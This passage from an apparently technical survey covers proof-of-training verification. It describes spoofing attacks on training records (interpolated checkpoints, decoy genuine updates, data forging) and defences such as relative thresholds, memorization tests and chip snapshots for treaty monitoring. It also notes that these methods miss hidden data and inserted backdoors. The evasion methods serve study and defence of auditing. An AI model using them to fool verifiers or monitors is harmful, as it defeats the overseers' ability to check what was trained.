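where α is a constant. Their reasoning starts from the fact that honest training succeeds despite hardware noise, so the noise probably does not turn updates far off course. An acceptance rule should therefore limit the difference in direction as well as in length. They prove that for any angle θ there is an α that keeps every accepted pair of updates within θ of each other.

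The law of cosines gives the size of that angle. Let a be the length of the shorter update and b the length of the longer one. The squared error is a² + b² − 2ab·cos θ, and the verifier accepts only if it is below α²a². For a given α, the angle can be widest when b = a. The condition then becomes 2a²(1 − cos θ) < α²a², or

cos θ > 1 − α²/2.

With α = 1, accepted updates point within 60° of each other, and neither is twice as long as the other. With α = 0.1, they are within 6° and differ in length by less than 10%.

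The rule has to compare the error with the shorter of the two updates. If the verifier used only ‖g‖, a re-run that barely changed the weights would give an error of almost exactly ‖g‖, which is at the limit for α = 1. The same error is far over the limit when compared with the tiny ‖g′‖.

The table below shows both rules on the normalized scale. The honest rows use round numbers for illustration and assume the noise shrinks with the update. The forged rows use the update length of 0.00013 from above.

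| Segment | ‖g‖ | ‖g′‖ | Error | Fixed rule, δ = 0.008 | Relative rule, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.001 | accept | accept (limit 0.05) |
| Honest, learning rate 100 times smaller | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | accept | accept (limit 0.0005) |
| Forged, re-run hardly moves | 0.00013 | 0.000001 | 0.00013 | accept | reject (limit 0.000001) |
| Forged, re-run moves as far in an unrelated direction | 0.00013 | 0.00013 | 0.00018 | accept | reject (limit 0.00013) |

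In the last row, the forger has raised the learning rate until the re-run's update is as long as the claimed one. The two updates still point in unrelated directions. In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, such directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the error is about √2 times the length of either update. Dividing the line into smaller pieces doesn't help, because the limit shrinks with the pieces. To pass, the forger needs data whose gradient points towards the stolen weights, which is the same difficulty that defeated Attack 1.

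In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the relative rule with α = 1 rejected both the infinitesimal attack and Attack 2. In all five runs, it also accepted an honestly trained model that used a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual.

They prove that a smallest sufficient threshold exists for any share of honest updates the verifier wants to accept, and that a largest permissible threshold exists for any share of spoofs it will tolerate. If the largest permissible threshold is smaller than the smallest sufficient one, no threshold can meet both aims. They do not claim that the rule is optimal, and the proofs do not give the threshold values. An honest segment could also fail the relative test if its update shrank to the scale of rounding errors.

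Setting α = 1 is loose because it permits an error almost as long as the update. A forger might compute real gradients and shift each checkpoint slightly towards the stolen weights, staying within the limit every time. Nobody has proved that forging such a record must take as much computation as training. Nguyen and colleagues also divide the error by the distance that the segment moved. A segment that nobody computed then scores 1, which exceeds their thresholds of at most 0.84. Several 2026 protocols also use relative tests, while others try to make training repeat bit for bit so that they need no threshold.

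### Genuine updates as a decoy

Fang and colleagues' second attack, blindfold top-Q, uses a trick Jia and colleagues had foreseen to exploit the rule of re-running the largest updates. In every epoch, the forger makes Q genuine updates with a very large learning rate and fills the rest with interpolated checkpoints, keeping the false updates smaller than the genuine ones. With Q = 5, the verifier always chose the five genuine updates and never re-ran a false one.

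With ten steps per segment, the forger trains for only the 13% of steps that the verifier repeats. Including interpolation, each segment takes an average of 3kQ/s + 1 forward passes, where s is the number of updates in an epoch. With 39 updates this is about 5, compared with 30 for honest training, so the whole forgery takes about 16% of the original run's computation.

If the verifier chooses segments at random after the prover has committed to its record, the forger can't control which ones are checked. In this example, 34 of the 39 segments in each epoch are false, so one random draw has an 87% chance of finding a false segment. Five different segments drawn at random would all be genuine about once in 576,000 epochs. But random selection only works if the false segments fail when the verifier re-runs them. Under a fixed threshold, the forger could make them pass by giving them tiny learning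 rates, so the verifier also needs the relative threshold.

Even then, checking a random sample does not show that the segments outside it are valid. Fang and colleagues define a representative subset as a set of updates that always contains an invalid one if the run contains any. Checking such a subset would be as good as checking everything, but nobody knows how to find one smaller than the whole run. A record with only a few false segments can still pass verification, with the probabilities calculated earlier.

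### Whether the final weights make a valid record cheaper

The spoofs so far contain updates that honest training would not produce. A forger might instead find a sequence of genuine updates that ends at the stolen weights and takes less computation than the original run. Jia and colleagues call this stochastic spoofing. Tighter thresholds and more re-running would not expose it, because every update would be valid.

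Fang and colleagues call a method c-cheap if it produces valid records with less than a fraction c of the average computation that honest training takes. Whether such a method exists is an open question. A deep network's loss has many minima, and nobody has established whether knowing where one lies helps to find a genuine path to it. The problem does not arise in the same way for simple convex models, because training them to convergence always reaches their single minimum.

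Fang and colleagues show that a forger could not expect to find a low-computation record by luck. Suppose the computation that honest runs need has a standard deviation of 10% of the average. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance that an honest run needs half the average or less to (0.1/0.5)², or 4%. The forger would need at least 27 honest runs for a two-in-three chance of such a run. A method that regularly produced low-computation records would concentrate on records that honest training rarely yields, and Fang and colleagues suggest a verifier might use this pattern to detect it.

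The experiments all suggest that a valid record cannot be forged with little computation. The first compared networks that differed only in their starting weights and batch order. The trained ResNet-20 models were about 71 apart in ℓ2 distance, and each had a length of about 55. Two perpendicular sets of weights of that length would be about 78 apart, so the models were almost as different as unrelated ones. A forger who does not aim for the stolen weights will therefore not reach them.

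Fang and colleagues next tested whether the forger could move the weights towards the target by choosing the order of the training data. From a new network, and again from one trained for 200 epochs, they took one step on each training image in turn. Every step moved the weights further from the target. They infer that no batch could bring the weights closer, since a batch's update is the average of its images' updates. That does not follow unless the steps are very small. Two images can each push the weights far to opposite sides and slightly towards the target. Either step alone increases the distance to the target, but their average reduces it.

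A third experiment used gradient descent to create artificial training data that would lead to the stolen weights. Reducing the distance to the target tended to raise the ordinary training loss, and vice versa. Finally, Fang and colleagues let the forger tamper with the optimizer, which the protocol forbids, by combining earlier updates in whatever proportions brought the weights closest to the target. The distance fell steadily but was still well above zero after 200 epochs, the full length of honest training. They conclude that valid records that take less computation than honest training probably do not exist at present, but accept that other attacks might succeed. Their evidence comes from two image classifiers, both tiny by current standards.

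Commitments make spoofing harder but don't rule it out. If the prover has to commit to all its data when it submits the record, a forger has to prepare every batch in advance. Without that commitment, it could wait for the verifier's choice and fit data only to the segments drawn, which in the example above would be 13% of the steps. The commitment also lets the owner keep its dataset private until the verifier asks for a batch, which leaves a thief with less data to use in a forgery. Fang and colleagues found that Zhang and colleagues' attacks required training data, though the experiment with the two halves of CIFAR-10 suggests that similar data may be enough.

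If the owner timestamped its record before the theft, a thief whose later record ends at exactly the same weights loses the dispute, even if every update in that record is valid. The timestamp does not help an owner who registered nothing, or a verifier checking a contractor when no rival record exists. A thief might also modify the stolen model and build a record for the new version, a kind of spoof that Fang and colleagues leave aside.

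### Changing the data in a true record

A developer hiding some of its training data can keep the true checkpoints and falsify only the record of which data it used. Thudi, Jia and colleagues introduced this attack as forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). They search another dataset for a batch that gives an update identical or similar to the original batch's. If the verifier accepts the substitute, the developer can deny having trained on a particular photograph or document. Forging breaks the assumption that a pair of checkpoints identifies the data used between them.

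*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors of these attacks with those of honest re-runs on fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks. The forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier that sets its threshold no higher than the honest errors it has observed would catch the existing attacks.

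Exact forging may be much harder. Suliman and colleagues write the problem for fully connected networks as a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but most are not valid images with pixel values from 0 to 255 and proper labels, and they conjecture that finding a valid one is infeasible. They also describe an argument by Baluta and colleagues that verifiers should accept no error at all. This would rule out the existing attacks but requires the original hardware and software.

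The threshold may need to be much tighter than α = 1. A batch of similar images could give an update within 60° of the original, so a rule that rejects tiny updates might still accept substituted data.

Another defence takes the choice of batches away from the trainer. *zkUnlearner* (2025) selects them with a verifiable random function, which produces random-looking values and a proof that nobody manipulated them. A trainer could still replace a deleted example with a near-copy that gives almost the same gradient, so *zkUnlearner* also requires a cryptographic proof of how similar each example's update is to the deleted data's, and flags suspicious examples.

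### Testing the record without the training data

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (USENIX Security 2025), Chang, Jiang and colleagues try to cover whole classes of forgery. They use "proof-of-training" for schemes in which a training record proves ownership of a model. They assume a stronger forger than Jia and colleagues do, one who knows the training data, the algorithms and the random seed.

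They sort forgeries by whether the forger runs a manipulated training program forwards or invents the checkpoints first, and by whether the training data come from the right source. They also assume that a forger cannot find a way to train to the target with less computation unless the program uses the target weights, and that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more computation than computing the update. These assumptions exclude much of what Fang and colleagues left open.

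Jia and colleagues dismissed a forgery that uses a penalty to pull training towards the stolen weights, because the verifier would see the penalty. Chang and colleagues take this forgery seriously because they assume that the prover submits its training code as an executable program whose workings are hard to inspect. A verifier could rule out the attack by insisting on readable code and implementing the training itself, but Chang and colleagues consider this too great a burden.

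They also broke a 2023 scheme by Yunpeng Liu and colleagues that checks six statistical properties of the checkpoints instead of re-running training. Their forger trained backwards from the stolen weights to the honest starting weights on wrongly labelled data, and saved a checkpoint every five epochs. Five properties were the same for the honest and forged records. The sixth, the largest distance between consecutive checkpoints, should be smaller in honest records under the scheme, but it was 0.021 for the honest record and 0.019 for the forgery. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar limit with gradient statistics. Fabricated runs that replayed genuine statistics looked no more anomalous than honest runs to any detector they tested.

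Chang and colleagues propose testing how much the checkpoints depend on the data. In an honest run, each update comes from the data, while a manipulated program relies partly on the stolen weights. Their theorem states that an honest record has more mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The proof relies on an informal claim that the manipulated updates are less varied. In a single plain gradient step, however, a pull towards a fixed target shifts every possible update by the same amount, so the updates vary just as much as before. The claim may still hold over many steps, but the proof does not establish it.

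Without seeing the training data, the verifier creates a small artificial dataset and adjusts it until training on it reproduces stretches of the prover's checkpoints. It then trains three new networks on this dataset and measures their accuracy on real test images. If the checkpoints contain information about genuine data, the new networks should do well. If several parties make rival claims, the verifier believes the one whose checkpoints lead to the highest accuracy.

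The experiments compared seven forged records with honest ones on three networks and two datasets. The table gives the accuracy from the honest record divided by the accuracy from the forged one, using the largest artificial dataset in each test. A value above 1 means the verifier chose correctly.

| Forgery | Range of ratios |
|---|---|
| Penalty that pulls training towards the stolen weights | 1.07–1.54 |
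| Tiny learning rates | 1.19–9.00 |
| Interpolated checkpoints without data | 1.43–10.8 |
| Training backwards from the stolen weights | 1.19–4.37 |

The verifier chose correctly every time, though sometimes by a small margin. With smaller artificial datasets it often chose wrongly. In the worst case, a forged record gave almost twice the accuracy of the honest one. The method also needs rival claims to compare, so a verifier cannot use it to decide whether to accept a single record from a contractor. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strict security proof for an implementation and have not applied the method to large language models.

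*PoLO* (2025) verifies training without re-running any of it. It divides training into stages and embeds a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model, in each stage's checkpoint. Each watermark is derived from the previous stage. The verifier checks the chain of watermarks and the model's accuracy. Because the verifier does not compare re-runs or examine the data, attacks based on interpolation, decoy segments or forged data do not apply, but the check also gives no direct evidence about which data the prover used.

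## Training transcripts for regulators and treaties

When the verifier is a government, the prover already holds the true transcript and needs to falsify only part of it. The prover might leave out a dataset, hide the last weeks of a run, report one long run as several short ones, or pass off a half-trained model as a random initialization.

Shavit considers both a regulator overseeing companies in its own country and a state checking whether another state is complying with a treaty. In the treaty case, the prover may control several companies and government hackers. He too models the prover as a covert adversary, and argues that refusing to cooperate would count against the prover, as in a financial audit. The rules could limit the total computation in a run, ban training text that contains code for cyberattacks, restrict reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), or cap the finished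 model's scores on agreed tests.

To find runs that the developer has not declared, Shavit starts from the chips that did the work.

### Snapshots logged by the chips

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into shards, one per chip. Each chip updates its shard at every training step, so its memory always holds a current piece of the model. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls the device) interrupts training at random moments, copies the shard to the prover's own storage, and hashes the copy. It then either stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

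The snapshots must be taken at random times, because a prover that knew when the next one was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The chip must also refuse firmware that the chipmaker has not signed, or the prover could install a version that doesn't log.

The prover must supply a transcript that accounts for each snapshot. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers. Even if each were rounded to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards, so a snapshot is a distinctive trace of the run that produced it. Shavit considers it plausible, but does not prove, that a prover would struggle to find a second legitimate transcript that produces the same values.

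Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check each serial number against a register of owners, compare the logged hashes with those the prover reported, and look for signs of tampering. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, but usually only by damaging it in ways an inspector would notice.

The register depends on tracking chips from the factory. Shavit wrote in 2023 that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so he thinks a group of governments could count their output and track each chip to its owner. Chipmakers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips by then, many without the necessary security features. The firmware also cannot reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so the verifier would have to exempt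 some chips. The verifier's guarantee would then cover only the chips the prover lets it monitor.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that logged a snapshot during a forbidden run. Suppose the run takes H arithmetic operations and lasts T days, the prover owns C chips, and each chip performs a operations a day. The run then occupies at least H/(aT) chips. If the firmware takes f snapshots a day on average, a chip has logged at least one within a monitoring period of Tₘ days with probability 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ). A randomly chosen chip is therefore incriminating with probability

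q = H/(aTC) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)).

To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to sample at least

s = ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q) · Tₘ/T

chips in each period. This is the sampling rule for segments applied to chips, with a correction because a long run gives inspectors several rounds.

Shavit assumes a snapshot every ten days, 30-day periods and a 90% chance of detection. If a prover has 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and spreads a run of about 10²⁵ operations over a year, the run occupies 314 chips, or 0.31% of the total. About 95% of those chips log a snapshot within a given period, so q, the share of all chips that log a snapshot of the run in that period, is 0.30%. Inspectors have to sample about 63 chips each period, or 771 a year.

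| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
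| Projected model, 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | – | 58 |

For worldwide monitoring, Shavit imagines 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors compliance with nuclear agreements, had 280 in 2021. For a run of fixed size, doubling either the number of chips or their speed doubles the number of inspections.

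Snapshots from the first H operations don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped training there. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least 2H operations. The 90% is only the chance of finding an incriminating snapshot. If the developer could explain that snapshot away with a false transcript half the time, the chance of exposure would fall to about 45%.

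A prover gains little by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. Shavit calculates that training 100 times as long on fewer chips lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors get more rounds. Using more chips for a shorter time never lowers it. Dividing the run among several companies is a more serious threat, because each company uses only a tiny share of its chips. The verifier would have to sample all the companies' chips as if they belonged to one prover, which is practical only for the largest runs.

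Shavit does not measure the system's overhead for the prover. He lists pauses for snapshots, storage for checkpoints that may take terabytes each, and computation to re-run segments, and says provers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. If 10,000 chips each take a snapshot every ten days, one of them pauses every 86 seconds on average, and in synchronized training the others may have to wait for it. If they do, one-second pauses would slow the run by a little over 1%.

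### The proof-of-training-transcript problem

The system also needs a way to tell whether a transcript is the original, which Shavit calls the proof-of-training-transcript problem. He writes the transcript as T = {M, D, W}, where M is the metadata, D is the ordered batches and W is the checkpoints. A protocol consists of a reporting procedure R, which the prover follows during training, and a verification procedure V.

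V must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁. A spoof is a transcript that differs from the true one by at least δ₃ insertions and deletions of data points, or by at least δ₄ on some measure of distance between hyperparameters. The protocol is J-efficient if V takes at most J time. It is F-hard if no method that takes less than F time can turn the true transcript into a spoof that V accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂.

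Unlike in proof-of-learning, F may have to exceed the training time. But read literally, Shavit's definition allows a spoof that passes half the time if δ₂ is small. The later definition by Choi and colleagues fixes this.

Shavit leaves finding a protocol that meets the definition to future work, but suggests ways to make forging harder. The chip could log a hash of the data and hyperparameters at the start of the run, when the prover cannot yet know which weights a later snapshot will capture. Requiring every run to start from weights generated from a short seed would stop a prover from reporting one long run as many short ones. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, because the prover must commit to its transcript before learning how they will examine it.

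To keep the data and weights confidential, Shavit proposes running the checks on a small cluster that both parties trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier supplies the hashes and the prover supplies the corresponding files. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, re-runs the chosen segment, and compares the relevant slice of the result with the shard that the chip recorded. It reports only whether the check passed. The cluster can then test whether the transcript complies with the agreed rules.

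The verifier sees only one shard of the model and cannot tell from it how large the training run was, so the prover has to keep transcripts for every run on a sampled chip, including small ones. The prover could try to invent the rest of a model around a genuine shard, but Shavit argues informally that this would be about as hard as forging a whole transcript.

### Different data, nearly the same update

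Forging works because a matching re-run shows only that the stated data could have produced the next checkpoint. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* applies forging to a developer that must remove somebody's data from a model but wants to avoid retraining. The developer keeps every genuine checkpoint and, in the training record, replaces the batches that contained the data with other batches. One dataset "forges" another if such substitutes can reproduce every step within an error ε.

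Large batches make replacements easier to find. A batch's update is the average of the updates that its examples would give individually. If those have total variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b, and Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(a batch's update is at least ε from the mean) ≤ σ²/(bε²).

If two batches are each within ε of the mean, they are within 2ε of each other. As b grows, the bound approaches zero for any fixed ε, so datasets drawn from the same source become interchangeable. The theorem is therefore most relevant to hiding a single photograph or document. A whole category of data, such as code for cyberattacks, may have a different average update from the data that replaces it.

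Thudi and colleagues tested the idea on LeNet-5 and the MNIST images of handwritten digits. For a step whose batch contained the target image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the true ones by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the images from a subset of 1,000, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. Each attempt takes one gradient calculation, so hiding an image used in each of N epochs takes N·M calculations with M attempts per step.

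These are absolute distances, which can mislead when the updates are tiny, and they exclude hardware noise. A verifier using different hardware from the prover might have to allow more noise, so it may not be able to set a threshold tight enough to catch such substitutes.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor the sequence of checkpoints can prove that a developer did not use a particular data point. The evidence has to come from the training procedure itself, in a form an outsider can audit.

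### A data order that the prover cannot choose

Choi and colleagues restrict the procedure by tying the order of the data to its content. Before training, the prover hashes every example in its dataset {d₁, …, dₐ}, joins the hashes and a random number end to end, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is the hash function and ∘ means joining end to end. The 32-bit random number s_rand lets the prover train on the same data more than once with different seeds. Public generators use the seed s to produce the starting weights and shuffle the examples. The prover leaves the last examples in the shuffled order out of training, and the verifier uses them as a validation set.

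Changing one bit of one example gives a new seed and an unrelated data order. A developer who trained on one dataset but reports a slightly different one must also report the new order, so almost every batch will differ from those in the real run. The seed also blocks attacks that fit data to chosen checkpoints, because altering a batch to produce a particular update changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and every other batch. The verifier can regenerate the starting weights, so it no longer needs to test them statistically.

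A forger could still try different seeds, hoping that honest training from one of them would end at the weights it wants. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would not work for most neural networks. The units in a 1,000-unit hidden layer can be arranged in 1,000! orders, about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷, without changing what the network computes. Gradient descent treats all these versions alike, so a random start is as likely to end near one as near another. If the versions are far apart, the chance of reaching the chosen one is negligible. The argument fails for simple linear models, and nobody has established exactly when it holds.

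### Memorization as a trace of recent data

The verifier still has to find out whether the run followed the declared order. Choi and colleagues found a sign that takes much less work to check than re-running the segments. Models fit the examples they have just trained on slightly better than similar examples they have not seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define memorization as

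M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d.

The increase in M from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁ to Wᵢ, written ΔM, tends to be larger for examples used in segment i than for other examples.

To test the declared order, the verifier estimates the median ΔM across the whole training set. It then picks some examples that the prover claims to have used in the segment and counts how many have a ΔM above the median. If the claimed order were unrelated to the real one, each example would have a 50% chance of being above the median. The chance of 70 or more out of 100 being above it would then be about 0.004%, so that result would be strong evidence for the declared order. The verifier can pool examples from all segments, so it needs only a few from each.

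A similar test looks for data that the prover claims to have used but skipped. The verifier finds the value of ΔM that 90% of the validation examples exceed. The model never trained on those examples, and a tenth of them fall below this mark. If the model trained on all the data in a segment, very few of the segment's examples should be below it. Skipped examples behave like validation examples, so a skipped share κ must satisfy

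κ ≤ (share of the segment's examples below the mark) / (share of validation examples below the mark).

If 5% of the segment's examples are below the mark, the prover skipped at most about half of the segment's examples. A high percentage below the mark does not prove that the prover skipped any, but it gives the verifier a reason to re-run the segment. The formula assumes that the prover skipped examples at random. A prover that skipped only examples closely resembling those it kept might pass, because training on the near-copies could also raise memorization of the skipped ones.

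Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on web pages from the OpenWebText dataset. The run covered about 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of text), just under one full pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. On average, memorization of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. The pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a random order.

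The tests also covered the Pythia language models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI has published the exact order of their training data. The effect was clearer in larger models and weakened as the learning rate fell near the end of training. In the last checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, the scores for trained and untrained data overlapped closely, but the effect was still clear in the largest. Sometimes 0.1% of the data was enough to see it.

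If the verifier samples 1% of the data, these tests take about 1.3% as much computation as training. This estimate comes from counting calculations rather than timing them. Each sampled training example requires about four loss calculations, and Choi and colleagues assume that each takes a third of the work of a gradient calculation. Re-running one of 18 segments adds another 5.6%.

### Which false transcripts the tests catch

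The memorization tests mainly help the verifier choose which segments to re-run. The verifier also looks for abrupt changes in the validation loss and for segments in which the weights moved unusually far. It re-runs any segment that fails a test, along with a few chosen at random. It includes the random segments because a prover could add hidden data to every segment, which would make all the weight changes larger, so none would stand out.

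Like Fang and colleagues, Choi and colleagues use a relative threshold for the re-run, but they divide the error by the average length of the two updates instead of the length of the shorter update.

They simulated four kinds of false transcript on GPT-2.

| False transcript | Simulation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing two runs together | Switch to another run after the ninth checkpoint | The weights jump, and memorization of data from before the join stops abruptly |
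| Interpolation | Train to the fifth checkpoint, then move in a straight line to the final weights | Memorization does not peak at the declared checkpoints |
| Claiming data that the model never saw | Skip 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | Too many examples have a low ΔM |
| Hiding extra data | Add 50% more of the same kind of text, or 5% of code from GitHub, to one segment | The weights move further than in neighbouring segments |

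A careful forger can choose the interpolated points so that the validation loss looks normal, but the verifier still used 1% of the data to detect that the memorization pattern was missing. In the tests with skipped data, the estimated upper bounds stayed close to the true shares over 20 random samples and separated honest segments from those missing only 5% of their data.

Hidden extra data is harder to detect, because the verifier cannot measure memorization of examples it does not know about. Even when the prover added 50% more text to a segment, the memorization test showed nothing unusual. Only the larger weight change and the result of re-running the segment revealed the addition. A prover could hide the larger change by dropping an equal amount of declared data, but the test for skipped data might then detect the omission.

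A prover that plans ahead can commit to an innocent dataset and secretly mix in a little undeclared data. The seed does not help catch this, because the declared data and their order are genuine. In the GPT-2 run, 5% of a segment is about 25 million tokens, far more text than any single book. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs. It also misses backdoors made by editing the weights slightly, and a prover might mask large changes by using a lower learning rate than it reports. Combining attacks might defeat tests that catch each one alone.

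The seed also requires the prover to have its data before training on it. A developer that receives data in large batches over time can make a new seed for each batch, but reinforcement learning produces its data during training, so the protocol does not cover it. Shavit nevertheless wants verifiers to be able to check how much reinforcement learning a developer has done. The experiments covered only language models with at most a billion weights, all much cheaper to train than the models a treaty would probably cover.

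### Plans for checks between rival states

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the developer's data and weights and will keep them secret. Rival states are unlikely to accept this, and plans from 2025 and 2026 focus on how they could check each other anyway.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computation needed for a given ability. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that. The first two assumptions would make Shavit's inspections harder, because inspectors would have to cover more sites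 and look for smaller runs.

Even so, Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and create a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where they could run checks without exposing confidential material. The separate data centre resembles Shavit's trusted cluster. The five-year estimate is a judgement about engineering and politics, and no working system yet supports it.

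*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organization), includes sample treaty rules. One would require developers to commit to all checkpoints, and to the training data used between them, with at least one independent body. Developers would not have to reveal the checkpoints or the data.

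Shavit relies on firmware inside the AI chips, but Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust the same complex chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore wants to collect the evidence from network cables. Optical splitters would copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers, and simple devices would hash it and send only the hashes to the verifier. The prover would keep the traffic, or be able to reproduce it, and would have to reveal randomly chosen parts on request. Because the hashes remain, the verifier could examine old records with tests developed later.

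The re-running would take place inside the prover's facility, on at least three small clusters with no outside connection. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each trust one of them. Every cluster would receive the same inputs, and no result would leave until the clusters' results agreed. Within each cluster, a small, simple computer would give the inputs to fast commercial chips but withhold the prover's claimed result, so a compromised chip could not copy it instead of doing the work.

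This plan is better developed for checking how a state uses finished models than for checking training. A finished model's inputs and outputs pass through the links that Cankaya wants to tap, but most training traffic passes between the chips and to storage, at much higher speeds. The verifier would have to treat the whole training cluster as one monitored unit or tap those faster links, probably by sampling their traffic at random. Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters would work at such speeds. Cankaya leaves open how to install and power the taps securely, and how to raise an alarm that a hostile state cannot suppress.

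Hidden computing would remain a problem even if the taps worked. As an optional defence, Cankaya proposes filling the servers' memory with random data and then requesting random parts of it at short notice. A server secretly using that memory for something else could not answer correctly in time. Researchers have only begun to test this on AI hardware.

States would also need to decide what a failed check means. A prover that cannot produce a file matching its hash has failed. If a re-run gives a different result, the prover may have lied about the workload, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Treating every mismatch as cheating would cause so many false alarms that a treaty would soon collapse, but excusing mismatches would let a cheater blame the equipment. Cankaya proposes that states test the system in advance to learn which false alarms are typical, and also agree in advance on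 stages of disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice. He does not say what those stages should be. If honest re-runs matched bit for bit, there would be fewer mismatches to investigate.

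## Making GPU training repeat bit for bit

Two honest runs differ because computers round the results of arithmetic. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format FP64 holds about 16 decimal digits, FP32 about seven and FP16 about three. Most additions produce more digits than the format can hold, so the hardware rounds the result to a nearby value that fits.

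The rounding depends on which numbers the hardware adds first. *HAWKEYE* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the FP16 numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. If the hardware adds −65,504 and 1 first, the exact sum is −65,503, but FP16 values of that size are 32 apart, so the result rounds back to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0 instead of 1.

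Training consists largely of long sums. Each entry in a matrix product is the sum of hundreds or thousands of smaller products, and a batch's gradient is the sum of contributions from all its examples. Adding the terms in a different order usually changes only the last digits of the result, but each training step starts from the result of the previous one. According to *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), this makes training extremely sensitive to single-bit changes.

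### What changes the order of a sum

A GPU divides a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial results. Some operations use atomic additions, which let many threads update one shared total without overwriting each other. The total depends on the order in which the threads add their results. Small delays in memory can change that order, so the same program can give different answers on the same machine.

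Software can also compute the same matrix product in several ways. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, picks a method according to the shape of the matrices. Some of its methods split each sum into parts, compute them separately and add the results. Other software times several versions and keeps the fastest, so a small difference in timing can change the arithmetic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that language models give varying answers to the same prompt mainly because the batch size, the number of prompts processed together, changes how the software splits its sums.

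Changing the GPU model adds further differences. GPUs differ in their number of cores and amount of fast memory, so libraries divide the work differently on each. Some hardware computes a × b + c in one instruction that rounds once, while other hardware multiplies, rounds, adds and rounds again. Hardware also differs in how it treats subnormal numbers, which are so close to zero that the format can store them only with reduced precision. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, note that Apple's GPUs replace subnormal numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

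GPUs can generate different random numbers from the same seed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports a test in which several NVIDIA GPUs generated random integers in PyTorch from the same seed. The results matched for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. For a list of 40,961, the oldest GPU gave different values, and at 69,633 a second one did too.

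Large runs also split their sums across many GPUs. In data parallelism, each GPU computes the gradient for part of the batch, while in tensor parallelism several GPUs share a single matrix multiplication. A communication library adds the partial results in an order that depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. A verifier that re-runs a thousand-GPU step on one GPU will therefore add the numbers in a different order unless the software prevents it. Ordinary data loaders can also change the batches when the number of GPUs changes.

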